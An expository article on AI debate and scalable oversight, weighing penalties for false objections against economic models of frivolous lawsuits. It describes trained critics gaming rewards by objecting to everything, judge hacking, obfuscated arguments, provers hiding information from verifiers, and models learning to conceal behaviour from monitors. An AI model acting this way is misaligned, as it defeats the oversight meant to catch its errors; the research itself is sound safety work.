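# Penalties for unfounded objections in AI debate and adversarial oversight

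## Objections in AI debate and the cost of a false one

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. Two models argue in front of a judge, either a person or a weaker model, who decides which is right. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it mainly as a way to train models. The winner receives a reward, and training makes the winning behaviour more likely next time. In a common version, one model gives an answer and the other attacks it. The attacker is rewarded for finding fault, so the designer has to decide how much to penalise it for alleging a fault that does not exist.

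### Why people need help with checking

Developers tune language models partly on human ratings. People compare or score outputs, and training pushes the model toward what the raters preferred. This works as long as raters can tell good outputs from bad ones. Irving and colleagues sort tasks by whether people can perform or judge them. A person can demonstrate some tasks. A person may be unable to perform others, such as a robot's backflip, but can still judge them. In a third group, the answers have flaws too subtle for a person to notice, even when the answer comes with an explanation.

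*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) gives the example of an AI that writes legal contracts several thousand pages long. Expert lawyers would need a very long time to confirm that one such contract does what the client wanted, and training needs many ratings. Raters who cannot really evaluate the work end up rewarding whatever looks good, including misleading and flattering answers (*Human-AI Complementarity*, 2025). According to *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), human checkers are fast becoming the weakest part of oversight, because people under time pressure make errors of judgment and training then builds those errors into the system. Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau et al., 2025) describes it as giving AI systems accurate feedback in training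 when human judges have limited skills and time.

An obvious remedy is a second model that points out flaws. In a contract, for example, it would only have to quote a few bad lines, and a person could judge those quickly. But the objection may itself be wrong in a way the person cannot see, and then someone has to find the error in it. Debate repeats this process, so that each objection can be met with another.

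### The game

In the original version of debate, both players see a question and state their answers. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the player who said the most true and useful things. One player's win is the other's loss. Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge follows this one line of argument to a point that is easy to check, without surveying all possible holidays.

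Irving and colleagues show that, in theory, a debate between perfect players could lead a judge limited to quick computations (polynomial time) to the right answer on any problem in PSPACE, a class that includes perfect play in long board games. Without a debate, the same judge could only check answers that come with a short proof, which limits it to problems in the class NP. The method depends on a claim they call empirical, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If the claim holds, a critic can expose a wrong answer, but somebody must also be able to refute the critic's false objections.

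In the experiment reported in "AI safety via debate", two players revealed pixels of a handwritten digit, one at a time, to a judge that could not see the rest of the image. With six pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. The players could choose misleading pixels but could not lie about their values, so the experiment did not test the effect of unsupported claims.

More recent experiments give the players different roles. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, use a proposer that produces a solution, a critic that agrees or disagrees with it, and a judge that rules on it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, use the same three roles on competition-style mathematics problems but, unlike Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, train both the proposer and the critic on the judge's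 verdicts.

### How a verdict becomes a reward

Training uses reinforcement learning. A model produces many outputs, each receives a numerical reward, and training makes outputs with high rewards more likely. Kenton and colleagues calculate the reward by asking the judge for its verdict eight times. The proposer's reward, *r*, is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's is 1 − *r*. If six of the eight votes go to the proposer, it receives 0.75 and the critic receives 0.25. The researchers use the correct answers only to measure the results, not in training.

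Suppose the proposer's answer is correct. If the critic concedes and all eight votes go to the proposer, the critic receives 0. If the critic invents an error, it still receives 0 when the judge is never fooled, and it receives 0.25 when the invention sways two votes. The cost of a failed objection is what an objector loses by objecting and failing rather than staying silent, and here it is zero. Kenton and colleagues subtract points from critiques that run too long, but not from false ones. Unsurprisingly, critics trained this way learned to object to almost everything.

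Irving and colleagues anticipated a similar problem. A Go player who is behind has reason to start a large, reckless fight, because a heavy loss counts the same as a narrow one, and they expected losing debaters to behave the same way. A desperate debater may find a subtle argument that turns out to be important, but it may also just lie. Irving and colleagues suggested that the judge award a score from −1 to 1 instead of a win or loss, so that reckless moves would lose points on average. They also suggested telling the judge to penalize misleading conduct when the other player exposes it. An average of eight votes is a graded score of a sort, but a critic that concedes to a correct answer already gets the lowest possible score, so a critic that bluffs instead cannot score any lower.

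### Four objections to one solution

Penalizing bad objections requires a definition of a bad objection. Suppose a proposer must count the whole numbers up to 100 that are divisible by 2 or by 3. The proposer writes three lines: there are 50 multiples of 2, there are 33 multiples of 3, so the answer is 83. The last line is wrong because the sum counts the 16 multiples of 6 twice, and the right answer is 67. The first two lines are correct, given a note elsewhere in the problem set that whole numbers start at 1.

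| Objection | What the critic writes | Is the attacked line wrong? | Does the stated reason hold? | Does the critic know it is baseless? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and supported | The last line counts 6 twice, as a multiple of 2 and as a multiple of 3. | Yes | Yes | No |
| True but unsupported | The last line is too high, because at most half of the numbers can qualify. | Yes | No | No |
| False but reasonable | The first line should say 51, because zero is even. (The critic has not seen the note.) | No | No | No |
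| Knowingly baseless | The second line is wrong, because there are 35 multiples of 3. (The critic counted 33.) | No | No | Yes |

An objection is unfounded if its stated ground fails when someone checks it, whether or not the answer it attacks is right. Only the complaint about double counting is sound by that definition. The objection that relies on the invented 35 is also frivolous, meaning that the critic knew it had no ground.

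A rule that penalizes failed objections uses only the column of this table that shows whether the reason holds, where the three unfounded objections look identical even though they deserve different treatment. The critic with the bad argument about "half of the numbers" was right that 83 is too high, and a designer might well want to keep hearing such suspicions. Sparing that objection while penalizing the mistake about zero requires knowing whether the attacked line is actually wrong, which is what the debate was supposed to find out.

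Separating the mistake about zero from the invented 35 requires knowing what the critic knew. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, the critic reasons privately before it writes, and neither the judge nor the proposer sees that reasoning. A developer could read it and penalize the critic for bluffing. However, Shah and colleagues warn that a similar step, using a monitor's findings as a training signal, may teach the model to hide the bad behaviour instead of dropping it.

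Even the one usable column is less reliable than it looks, because the rule can only use the judge's opinion of whether the reason holds, and a weak judge may also reject the complaint about double counting.

The U.S. Supreme Court drew a similar line in *Christiansburg Garment Co. v. Equal Employment Opportunity Commission* (1978), which decided when a losing plaintiff in a discrimination suit may have to pay the defendant's legal fees. A federal agency had sued a company and lost because the charge behind the suit was no longer pending when Congress gave the agency the power to sue over pending charges. The company argued that it was owed fees because it had won, and the agency argued that a losing plaintiff should pay only if it had acted in bad faith. The Court rejected both positions. It held that a losing plaintiff may have to pay if the claim was frivolous, unreasonable or groundless,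 even if the plaintiff sincerely believed in it. But losing does not prove that a claim was any of these, and the Court warned that penalties based on hindsight "could discourage all but the most airtight claims". The agency paid nothing because its argument had been reasonable. To apply this test, a court has to judge how the claim looked at the outset, and it is far from obvious that a judge weaker than the debating models could do the same.

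### What false objections and silence each cost

False objections use up the judge's attention. Irving and colleagues expected human time to be too scarce for people to judge every debate, so they proposed training a model to predict human verdicts. Shah and colleagues note that human judges have limited patience and attention. Worse, some false objections persuade the judge. A correct answer then earns little reward, and training pushes the proposer away from it.

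Withholding a sound objection does the opposite damage. If a critic notices the double counting but stays silent because the penalty for a failed objection is too high, the wrong answer of 83 is accepted, and training rewards the proposer for ignoring overlaps. This loss of sound objections is usually called chilling. In people it requires fear of the penalty, but a model would only need to have earned more reward for silence in training.

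Elasky and colleagues roughly measured how much critics help by comparing debate with an arrangement in which the proposer argues for its own answer and nobody replies. In three of five pairings of models, judges endorsed wrong answers 7.3 to 10 percentage points less often with debate, and rejected right answers about as often. In the other two pairings, debate made no measurable difference. In those pairings, the critic was about as good as the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked much less for itself once a critic had spoken.

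They also argue that accepting a wrong answer is the worse error, because it teaches a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, whereas rejecting a right one merely withholds a reward. If that is correct, a designer should tolerate many false objections to get one sound one. This seems right as long as wrongful rejections stay occasional. But reinforcement learning depends on differences between scores, and if a critic can get right and wrong answers alike rejected, both earn about the same and the proposer has nothing to learn from. The steady rejection rates are little reassurance, because Elasky and colleagues did not train their critics to win and left them free to agree, unlike a critic that is rewarded only when the answer is rejected.

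In a blog post accompanying the paper of the same title, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton argue that the critic can behave like a zealous defence attorney, and may even lie, provided that the pressure produces better answers. After training, developers keep only the proposer's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. This is a fair point, and it means that a false objection matters only through its effect on the judge, so the case for a penalty rests on the judge's mistakes. Those mistakes were serious in preliminary runs that didn't limit the length of critiques. The critic turned to judge hacking, winning the judge's approval by exploiting its errors instead of being right, and the proposer's accuracy collapsed.

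### Why a doubt costs less than its answer

Debate relies on sound objections being quick to make and quick to check. "The last line counts 6 twice" takes a moment to write and a moment to verify. An unfounded objection is also quick to write, but checking it takes longer. A critic can assert in one sentence that there are 35 multiples of 3, and the judge then has to count them. In a proof with hundreds of steps, the critic can object to any step, while the proposer has to make all of them convincing. The original rules deliberately add to this imbalance by letting a debater win by showing a flaw in just one of the opponent's arguments, because debates could not stay short otherwise.

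The order of play also favours the critic. Brown-Cohen and Kenton note that the critic sees the finished answer and can tailor its objection to it, whereas the proposer must write an answer that will withstand any objection. In the basic version of their game, the proposer cannot reply. The judge's task is hard too, because the verdict concerns only the final answer. A faulty step can lead to a correct result, so a judge that accepts an objection to one step may still have to work out the whole problem.

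Sometimes a sound objection is hard to substantiate. In an obfuscated argument, for example, the honest side cannot locate the flaw even if it knows that one exists. A heavy penalty for failed objections would fall hardest on critics in that position.

Kenton and colleagues dealt with the bluffing by capping critiques at 150 words. The cap worked, but it limits sound critiques as well as unsound ones, and they concede that it can keep a critic from fully explaining a subtle error. A penalty for failed objections seems more precise in theory. Whether debate and similar schemes should impose one, and how large it should be, depends on how many false objections it would stop and how many sound ones it would discourage.

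### The comparison with lawsuits

Courts have faced much the same problem for far longer. A plaintiff can file a weak claim cheaply, the defendant has to spend money to resist even a groundless one, and the court can err. Legal systems also differ in who pays the legal costs, which lets researchers compare the rules. Under the American rule each side pays its own lawyers, while under the loser-pays rule, also called the English rule, the losing side also pays the winner's costs.

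Irving and colleagues recommended studying legal argument as a model because experts in court explain details to judges and juries who lack their knowledge. They also noted that debaters in their game, unlike lawyers, may choose what to argue for. That difference has shrunk, because a critic that receives 1 − *r* gains from every vote against the answer, whatever the answer is, and so is in much the same position as a lawyer with a client.

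Plaintiffs can also settle or run out of money, and most sue rarely, whereas a critic in training objects repeatedly and has nothing at stake except the next reward. Evidence from courts can therefore suggest the direction of a penalty's effect, but it is a much weaker guide to how large the penalty should be for a model.

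## Debate protocols that end at the first challenge

In some formal versions of debate, the critic may challenge only once, and that challenge ends the game. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes one such protocol. This protocol has no fine for a failed challenge, yet false objections do almost no harm to an honest proposer. The reasons help show when debate needs a fine.

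The paper aims to fix a weakness in the original theory, which assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. In the new protocols, the honest side needs roughly as much computation as it takes to solve the problem, even if the dishonest side has unlimited computing power. The judge, called the verifier, consults human judgement a fixed number of times, however long the work is. In return, the proposer must lay out all of its work in steps that a person could check.

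### One abort and one check

In the simplest version, the proposer, A, writes out every step. The critic, B, names one step as wrong, and the verifier checks only that step. A wins if the step is right, and B wins if it is wrong. Objecting to a correct answer leaves B no worse off, because B cannot stay silent, and no better off, because the check is exact.

Human judgement is rarely exact, so the paper has a second version for uncertain judgements. Suppose a researcher asks whether caffeine improves learning in college students. A has to search the literature, discard studies with clear methodological flaws and analyse the rest. Raters may disagree about whether a particular study is flawed. A claims that the whole procedure would end in "yes" at least two times in three, and B disputes this. They then go through the steps in order:

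1. A states the probability that the step comes out "yes", given the earlier steps it depends on. For example, A might say that three raters in four would find a clear flaw in a certain study.
2. A and B together draw a random number that neither controls alone. It settles the step as "yes" or "no", with the probability A stated.
3. B sees the result and either lets the game continue or aborts.
4. If B aborts, the verifier samples human judgements of that one step and compares the share of "yes" answers with A's figure. A wins if the two are close enough, and otherwise B wins.
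5. If B never aborts, the last step decides the game. A wins on "yes" and B wins on "no".

Under the last rule, B can win without objecting. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) say in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that A wins whenever nobody aborts, but the rules they reprint match the original. The difference matters because if B always lost by staying silent, a failed objection could never leave B worse off.

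The error that the verifier allows A depends on a number *K*, which measures how sensitive the procedure is to its judgements. If no judgement's probability shifts by more than some small amount, the chance of a final "yes" shifts by less than *K* times that amount. The allowed error is 1/(4*d*), where *d* is 150*K* rounded up. For *K* = 1 that is 1/600, and the stated formula then calls for about 20 million samples of the disputed step. This number doesn't grow with the length of the work, as the theory requires, but nobody could collect that many human ratings. The constants presumably suit the proof more than any practical use, and the version the researchers checked by computer in the proof language Lean has different ones.

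If the procedure ends in "yes" more than two times in three, an honest A wins at least three games in five, whatever B does. If it ends in "yes" less than one time in three, an honest B keeps a dishonest A from winning more than two games in five. Repeating the game and taking the majority result widens the gap between these two win rates.

The guarantee that an honest A wins three in five games is low mainly because the procedure itself sometimes ends in "no", which can make A lose up to a third of games even without B's objections. The proof gives A a slightly higher winning chance of at least 63.4%, and B's right to abort accounts for little more than one percentage point of the gap between that and two thirds.

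### What a failed abort costs the critic

This calculation counts a win as 1 and a loss as 0, and assumes that A is honest and its stated probabilities are accurate. If B aborts, it wins only if the verifier's sample is badly off, and the proof shows that the chance of this is below 1 in 50. If B stays silent, it wins whenever the last step comes out "no". The penalty for aborting is therefore B's chance of winning by staying silent, minus the small chance that the sample is badly off.

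| Point in the game | B's chance if it stays silent | B's chance if it aborts | Cost of aborting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a game that ends in "yes" two times in three | 33% | Under 2% | Over 31 points |
| Late in a game where the earlier steps favour "yes" | 5%, say | Under 2% | Over 3 points |
| The last step has come out "yes" | 0% | Under 2% | Nothing |
| The last step has come out "no" | 100% | Under 2% | Over 98 points |

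An abort hurts a critic only if it was going to win. B sees the result of the last step before it decides, so if that result is "yes", B is certain to lose by staying silent and can't do worse by aborting. A critic trained only to win then has no reason to hold back. It might well end up challenging every correct answer that would otherwise make it lose, much as Kenton and colleagues' critics did when there was no penalty for a failed objection.

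### Why the false objections do little harm

The protocol tolerates such a critic because B gets only one challenge and the check is accurate. Suppose B could keep challenging until it succeeded, and each false challenge had an independent 1 in 50 chance of success. B would then win more often than not within 35 attempts. If the judge wrongly upheld one false challenge in four, three attempts would be enough. Limiting B to one challenge would help with that judge too, but an honest A could still lose a quarter of its games to false objections. Any penalty would have to allow for the judge's errors.

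Even with the accurate check, a fine could spare the verifier some sampling, though it would hardly change who wins. If the fine for a failed abort were slightly more than 1/49 of the value of a win, B would no longer expect to gain by aborting from a lost position. Blockchain systems that settle disputes with a similar single-step check require a deposit from challengers.

"Accurate" here means matching what raters say, because the verifier compares A's figure with their judgments. A therefore has to predict the raters, including their mistakes. If raters regularly misjudge some kind of study, B can search the whole procedure for a step that depends on such a study and challenge A there. A loses if it reported the truth. If it predicted the raters' mistake, it survives the challenge, but the mistake goes into the answer. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras allow for random disagreement among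 raters and leave open whether their results extend to raters who are wrong about some questions.

The tolerance also makes some true objections fail. If A's figure is off by less than the tolerance, a critic that aborts over it will almost certainly lose. Holland and colleagues show that A can exploit this by misstating many of its figures slightly, which barely affects its chance of winning. A can use these errors to pass the verifier information unrelated to the question, and the amount may grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The researchers propose an extra check for discrepancies that persist over several rounds, since a challenge to one step cannot expose a pattern.

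Another option is to remove the critic. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies doubly efficient protocols with a single prover, in which no one is rewarded for objecting.

### Cross-examination and the losing side's gamble

A and B draw their random number by questioning independent copies of each other. This is a form of cross-examination, which Barnes and Christiano (2020) introduced in *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* because dishonest debaters often escaped by changing what their words meant. Their debates were between people on physics puzzles, and they wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

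For example, a debater defends the false claim that there are five primes up to 10 by counting three up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". The second count is right only if it includes 5, which is already in the first count. The debater says that "between" includes 5 if the opponent attacks the second count, and that it excludes 5 if the opponent attacks adding the two counts together.

Cross-examination stops this by letting the opponent question a copy of the debater as it was before the attack. The copy doesn't know how the opponent will attack, so it can't choose the convenient meaning. If it commits to one meaning, the opponent attacks the part of the argument that is false under that meaning. If several copies give different answers, the opponent shows the contradiction to the judge. With a language model, making such a copy only requires deleting the later messages from its input. A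 critic with a sound objection can then support it with a short quotation, which is far easier to check than a dispute over what someone meant.

People can't be copied, so Barnes and Christiano sketched an untested version with teams of two. One member of each team leaves the room while the others debate. A debater can call a challenge if they suspect that their opponent has changed an answer to suit how the argument later went. The opponent's partner then reads only the earlier part of the debate and answers the same question. The challenger's partner sees both answers, and the challenger's team wins the entire debate if that partner correctly guesses which answer came from the opponent's partner.

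A comment under the post pointed out that a blind guess in the team version is right half the time, so a dishonest team should call a challenge as soon as its chance of convincing the judge falls below 50%. This holds even if a wrong guess loses the debate, because a team with a 30% chance of winning by argument has a 50% chance if it guesses. Another comment called this flaw fatal and argued that a baseless challenge must have only a tiny chance of success. The abort rule meets that condition, with a chance below 1 in 50.

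A fine could also stop the gamble, but only if it came on top of losing the debate. For the team with the 30% chance, the fine would have to exceed 0.4 times the value of a win. An honest team whose challenges succeed nine times in ten would lose an average of only 0.04 times the value of a win per challenge from a fine of that size. A fine can therefore separate honest challengers from gamblers quite well, as long as the honest ones succeed much more often.

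Barnes and Christiano had noticed a similar problem in their main rules, which let debaters object to each other's claims and concede objections. A dishonest debater with a 10% chance of winning gains by raising any objection that is more likely than that to succeed, and an honest debater should contest the objection only if that gives better odds than conceding. Silence and concession therefore depend on the state of the game as well as on what the debaters believe. Barnes and Christiano had told judges to treat conceded objections as probably valid and unchallenged claims as probably sound, but they were "pretty sure" that this was wrong.

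*Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem*, published in December 2020, describes dishonest debaters who kept a debate going by returning to the same question. A rule added in response requires a debater to give up a little of its score to choose which part of the argument the debate examines next. If neither debater is willing to do so, the debate ends. This discourages stalling, but the deduction is the same whether the debater's complaint turns out to be right or wrong.

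### Knowing that an argument is wrong but not where

The same update reports that the new rules did not solve the problem of obfuscated arguments, in which even the dishonest debater may not know where the flaw is.

Its example uses RSA-2048, a very large product of two primes. Factoring it is extremely hard, but a quick test shows it is not prime. A dishonest debater claims it has no factors, and argues that there are none below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that one of these statements is false but not which one, because knowing that would mean being able to factor the number. If the debate moves to one half, the dishonest debater splits that half again.

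The problem arose in the physics debates without anyone deliberately using cryptography. Barnes, playing both sides of a debate about water squirting from two pipes, was confident that the water must travel equally far from both, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. She then used Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's pressure to its speed, to argue for the opposite answer, and could not find the flaw in her argument. Barnes and Christiano report that they could construct such arguments for all the physics questions they were studying.

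A rule that requires critics to substantiate every objection works badly here. Suppose an argument has 1,024 steps and one hidden flaw, and the critic must narrow the argument to a single step by choosing between halves ten times. If it can only guess, it finds the flaw in one of every 1,024 debates on average. In the rest, it accuses a correct step, and the judge records an unfounded objection even though the critic was right about the conclusion.

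If a critic also loses by staying silent, it is no worse off guessing. But a penalty of just a thousandth of the value of a win would make silence the better choice, and training would then teach an honest critic to accept an argument it knows is false. The same penalty would barely affect a critic that bluffs and wins half of its challenges. Because honest challenges succeed less often here than bluffs do elsewhere, no single penalty can deter the bluffs without also deterring the honest critic.

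Removing the penalty doesn't help this critic, which still loses 1,023 debates out of 1,024. Dropping the requirement to locate the flaw creates the opposite problem. A dishonest critic can then claim that a long, correct proof has a flaw somewhere, and the judge can't easily distinguish that proof from an obfuscated one, in which almost every step is also correct. In the honest physics arguments that Barnes and Christiano wrote out, judges often had to be at least 99% confident about a single step to favour the honest side, and Barnes and Christiano thought this was probably unreasonable to expect. Buhl and colleagues conclude that a dishonest debater in the older protocols can use obfuscation to force a draw.

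Doubly-efficient debate prevents obfuscation by making A write out every step of the argument, so that B can check each one and find the error. For a large computer program, this would mean documenting how and why every piece of the code works. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) points out that a version people can judge may be too long for the AI to produce, even when the AI's own computation is short. Protocols that explore only part of the argument don't require A to write it all out, but they allow obfuscation again.

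### Letting the critic state a probability

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol in which the critic does not have to find the flaw. A prover breaks its claim into subclaims, and the critic, called the estimator, gives each one a probability of being true. The prover must then say whether one of these probabilities is too high or too low, and the debate moves on to that subclaim. Human judgement decides the last round. The payoffs are zero-sum, and the prover gains in proportion to the estimator's error if it named the right direction and loses in proportion if it named the wrong one.

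Suppose an obfuscated argument has ten subclaims, one of them is false, and nobody knows which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. The prover then picks one subclaim, and human judgement settles whether it is true. If the prover says that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 in the nine cases out of ten where the subclaim is true and loses 0.9 in the tenth, so on average it gains nothing. The estimator can in effect report that one subclaim is false, without identifying it, and receive no penalty.

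The protocol does penalise the estimator for false doubt. If all ten subclaims are true and the estimator gives each one 90%, the prover can pick any of them, say the figure is too low and gain 0.1. If the estimator had said 50%, the prover would gain 0.5. This penalty for unfounded objections grows with how far the estimator overstates its doubt, but it depends on the prover being able to recognise the error and on the final judgement being right.

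In the full protocol, the estimator can also contradict itself between rounds, for example by doubting a claim and then accepting everything that supports it. The prover earns a reward for predicting the direction of the inconsistency. The stakes rise each round, so an honest prover that eventually predicts one correctly gains more than it lost in earlier rounds.

The difficulty arises when a correct argument depends on every step. In a proof with ten necessary steps, an estimator can reject the conclusion outright while giving each step a 90% probability, as if exactly one were false. With a thousand steps, it can do the same while giving each step 99.9%. The penalty for this false doubt becomes very small, and the honest proof looks just like an obfuscated one from the probabilities alone.

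Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee success for an honest prover only if its argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims cannot change the conclusion much. Their example is a claim that most studies of a drug find it effective, when two thirds of them do. To overturn that majority, the estimator must underestimate the probability of each favourable finding by 25 percentage points, which gives the prover a large error to exploit. The stability measure, ρ, is 4 here and would be 10 for the ten-step proof. The original theorem used a faulty definition of stability, which a revised version corrected in July 2026.

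According to the proof, an estimator can counter a dishonest prover even without stability, with only moderately more computation. The increase is moderate only if each round has few subclaims, because the bound contains the factor 2^(3*q*) for *q* subclaims, which is about a billion when *q* is ten. The proof shows that a suitable estimator exists, but the procedure that constructs it needs the correct answers, so training would have to find the estimator some other way. The guarantee also concerns average rewards over many questions, so the judge may still be wrong about a particular one.

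The protocol rejects a correct argument if the honest prover can't find a stable version of it. The burden of not knowing where a flaw lies has moved from honest critics to honest provers with unstable arguments. This is probably better for safety, because the protocol rejects some correct answers rather than accepting false ones. Mathematical proofs would be affected most, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving those to proof-checking software and debating only claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

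## Economic models of weak lawsuits

When a failed objection carries no penalty, a critic has an obvious reason to attack a correct answer. It is harder to explain why a person would bring a lawsuit that will probably fail, because even under the American rule a plaintiff who goes to trial has to pay a lawyer. As Bone explains in *Modeling Frivolous Suits*, no rational person would spend thousands of dollars on trying a hopeless case. The plaintiff might hope for a settlement, a payment in return for dropping the suit, but a defendant who knew that the case was hopeless could refuse.

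Bone also notes that reliable data on frivolous suits are very scarce. Economists have instead built models of what each side would do if it cared only about its average gain or loss in money. Most of these models explain weak suits by the settlements defendants pay. AI debate has little that resembles a settlement, so the model that fits it best is one in which plaintiffs sue in the hope that the court will mistakenly rule for them.

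### Nuisance value

Rosenberg and Shavell (1985), in *A Model in Which Suits Are Brought for Their Nuisance Value*, assume that both sides know exactly how weak the case is. They move in this order:

1. The plaintiff decides whether to file a claim and demand a settlement.
2. The defendant pays, ignores the claim or prepares a defence. Ignoring it means losing by default.
3. If the defendant prepares a defence, the plaintiff withdraws or goes to trial.

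In one example, filing costs $25, a defence costs $200, and a trial would cost the plaintiff another $100 for a 1% chance of winning $1,000. The defendant knows that the plaintiff would not pay $100 for a chance worth $10. But the defendant has to spend $200 on a defence before the plaintiff gives up, so it is cheaper to settle for $180, which leaves the plaintiff with a profit of $155 after the filing cost.

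This works because the claim is cheap to make and expensive to answer. Wagener's *Modeling the Effect of One-Way Fee Shifting on Discovery Abuse* describes a similar imbalance in American antitrust suits. A complaint needs little evidence, but once a court lets it proceed, the plaintiff can demand huge numbers of documents. Such demands can account for up to 90% of the cost of a case.

In Rosenberg and Shavell's model, a loser-pays rule ends nuisance suits. A plaintiff who withdraws counts as the loser, so the defendant gets the $200 back and has no reason to settle.

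The threat that produces nuisance settlements can also help people with good claims. Suppose a plaintiff has a 70% chance of winning $300, but a trial would cost $250. The claim is worth $210 on average, so the plaintiff would not go to trial, but could still settle for up to $200, the defendant's cost of defending the claim. Under loser-pays, the same plaintiff would go to trial and could demand the full $300. In these two examples, loser-pays removes the bad claim and strengthens the good one. Rosenberg and Shavell still do not recommend it, because it would affect every other kind of suit and might lead to more trials.

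Defendants have other ways to protect themselves. A defendant who faces 1,000 similar suits might spend $20,000 on evidence that answers all of them, plus another $50 on each suit. The average defence then costs $70, and a plaintiff cannot demand more than that. A defendant may also fight a few suits at a loss to gain a reputation for toughness.

### Bluffing

Bebchuk (1987), in *Suing Solely to Extract a Settlement Offer*, grants that nuisance value may explain many weak suits but doubts that it explains all of them, because defendants often have to spend very little before the plaintiff has to spend something too. In Bebchuk's model, the defendant pays because weak suits can't be told apart from strong ones. Only the plaintiff knows what a trial would be worth, and filing is free. The defendant knows only how common each kind of plaintiff is, and makes one settlement offer or none. The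 plaintiff then accepts, goes to trial or drops the suit. Bluffers, who would lose money by going to trial, always drop the suit if they receive no offer.

A higher offer avoids more trials, but it also wastes more money on bluffers. Suppose that a trial would be worth anything from 0 to 100 to genuine plaintiffs, with every value equally likely, and that it would cost the two sides 60 in total. Bebchuk's formula then gives these results:

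| Share of bluffers | Defendant's best offer | Genuine plaintiffs who go to trial |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 40% |
| One in five | 35 | 65% |
| Three in eight or more | Nothing | 100% |

The bluffers therefore hurt genuine plaintiffs, who receive lower offers and have to go to trial more often. Bone considers this the most serious effect of frivolous suits, worse than the cost of fighting them.

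According to Bone, a 1990 model by Avery Katz predicts that higher filing costs will not deter frivolous suits. A simplified game shows how this could happen. Suppose every plaintiff asks for 50, a trial against a genuine plaintiff would cost the defendant 100, and bluffers drop their suits if the defendant refuses to pay. If fewer than half of the plaintiffs are bluffers, the defendant does best to pay everyone, which attracts more bluffers. If more than half are bluffers, the defendant does best to refuse everyone, which drives bluffers away. The share of bluffers therefore settles at one half, and the defendant pays just often enough for them to break even, which is one time in ten if the filing fee is 5 and one time in five if it is 10. The higher fee makes the defendant pay more often but doesn't change the share of bluffers.

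A fine for dropping a suit also has no effect on the share of bluffers if the court keeps the money. In this game, a fine paid to the defendant reduces bluffing because it gives defendants more reason to call a bluff. Such a fine, set at 100, would reduce the share of bluffers to a quarter.

### Costs that fall in stages

A plaintiff may also credibly threaten to go to trial even though the whole case would cost more than it is worth. Bebchuk (1996), in *A New Theory Concerning the Credibility and Success of Threats to Sue*, explains this by the timing of costs, since money the plaintiff has already spent no longer affects the decision to continue.

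Schwartz and Wickelgren (2007), in *Advantage Defendant*, go through Bebchuk's main example. The claim is worth 100 on average, and a full case would cost each side 140. If the sides had to pay all of this at once, the plaintiff would not sue and the defendant would offer nothing. Now suppose the costs fall in two stages of 70, with a chance to settle before each:

1. Before the second stage, the plaintiff can spend another 70 to win 100, so the threat to continue is real. The plaintiff would accept anything above 30, and the defendant would pay anything up to 170.
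2. Bebchuk assumes that each side is equally likely to make a single final offer, so the settlement at this point averages 100.
3. Because 100 is more than 70, it is worth the plaintiff's while to pay for the first stage.
4. The defendant knows this from the start, and settles for an average of 100 before either side has spent anything.

In *On Divisibility and Credibility* (1996), Bebchuk shows that dividing the costs more finely can help the plaintiff and never hurts. Rasmusen points out that paying a lawyer in advance has a similar effect, since a plaintiff whose lawyer already draws a salary can go to trial at little extra cost.

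Schwartz and Wickelgren think the result depends on the final offers. In real negotiations, a defendant can answer any demand with a counter-offer. If the defendant keeps offering 30, or slightly more, the plaintiff gains nothing by continuing and cannot get more. A settlement of 30 doesn't justify spending 70 on the first stage, so the original threat fails. This seems a strong objection to the example, but a weaker one to the general point about money already spent.

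They also argue that staged costs can help a defendant with a poor defence. Suppose a claim is worth 200, and a defence that costs each side 140 would reduce it to 100. The defendant would not pay 140 to save 100, but after spending the first 70, it would spend the second 70 to save 100. The plaintiff would then have to pay another 70 for a claim now worth 100, and so would settle for 30. Because the plaintiff foresees spending 70 to reach a settlement of 30, it drops a claim worth 200. Most of the literature is about plaintiffs who exploit the cost of litigation, but a defendant in the wrong can do so too.

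### Gambling on the court's mistakes

Bebchuk and Chang (1994), in *An Analysis of Fee-Shifting Based on the Margin of Victory*, assume that every suit goes to trial rather than settling. The plaintiff estimates the strength of the case. The court forms its own estimate, which may be too high or too low, and the plaintiff wins if the court's estimate passes a fixed threshold. Bebchuk and Chang call a suit meritorious if the plaintiff believes it deserves to win, and frivolous otherwise. They look for a rule under which plaintiffs bring every meritorious suit and no frivolous ones.

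If plaintiffs could predict the ruling, a loser-pays rule would deter all losing suits and no winning ones, because winners would recover their costs. The American rule, under which each side pays its own costs, would also deter losing suits, but it would discourage winning suits that cost more than the award.

Neither rule works reliably once the court can surprise the plaintiff. Let *p* be the plaintiff's chance of winning, *D* the award, *a* the plaintiff's costs and *b* the defendant's. On average, a suit is then worth

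- *pD* − *a* under the American rule, and
- *pD* − (1 − *p*)(*a* + *b*) under loser-pays.

A plaintiff with a 10% chance of winning 100 can expect to gain by suing under either the American rule or loser-pays, if the case costs each side 5. Under the American rule, each side pays its own costs, so the suit's expected value is 10 − 5 = 5. Under loser-pays, the plaintiff has a 90% chance of paying both sides' costs, so the expected value is 10 − 0.9 × 10 = 1.

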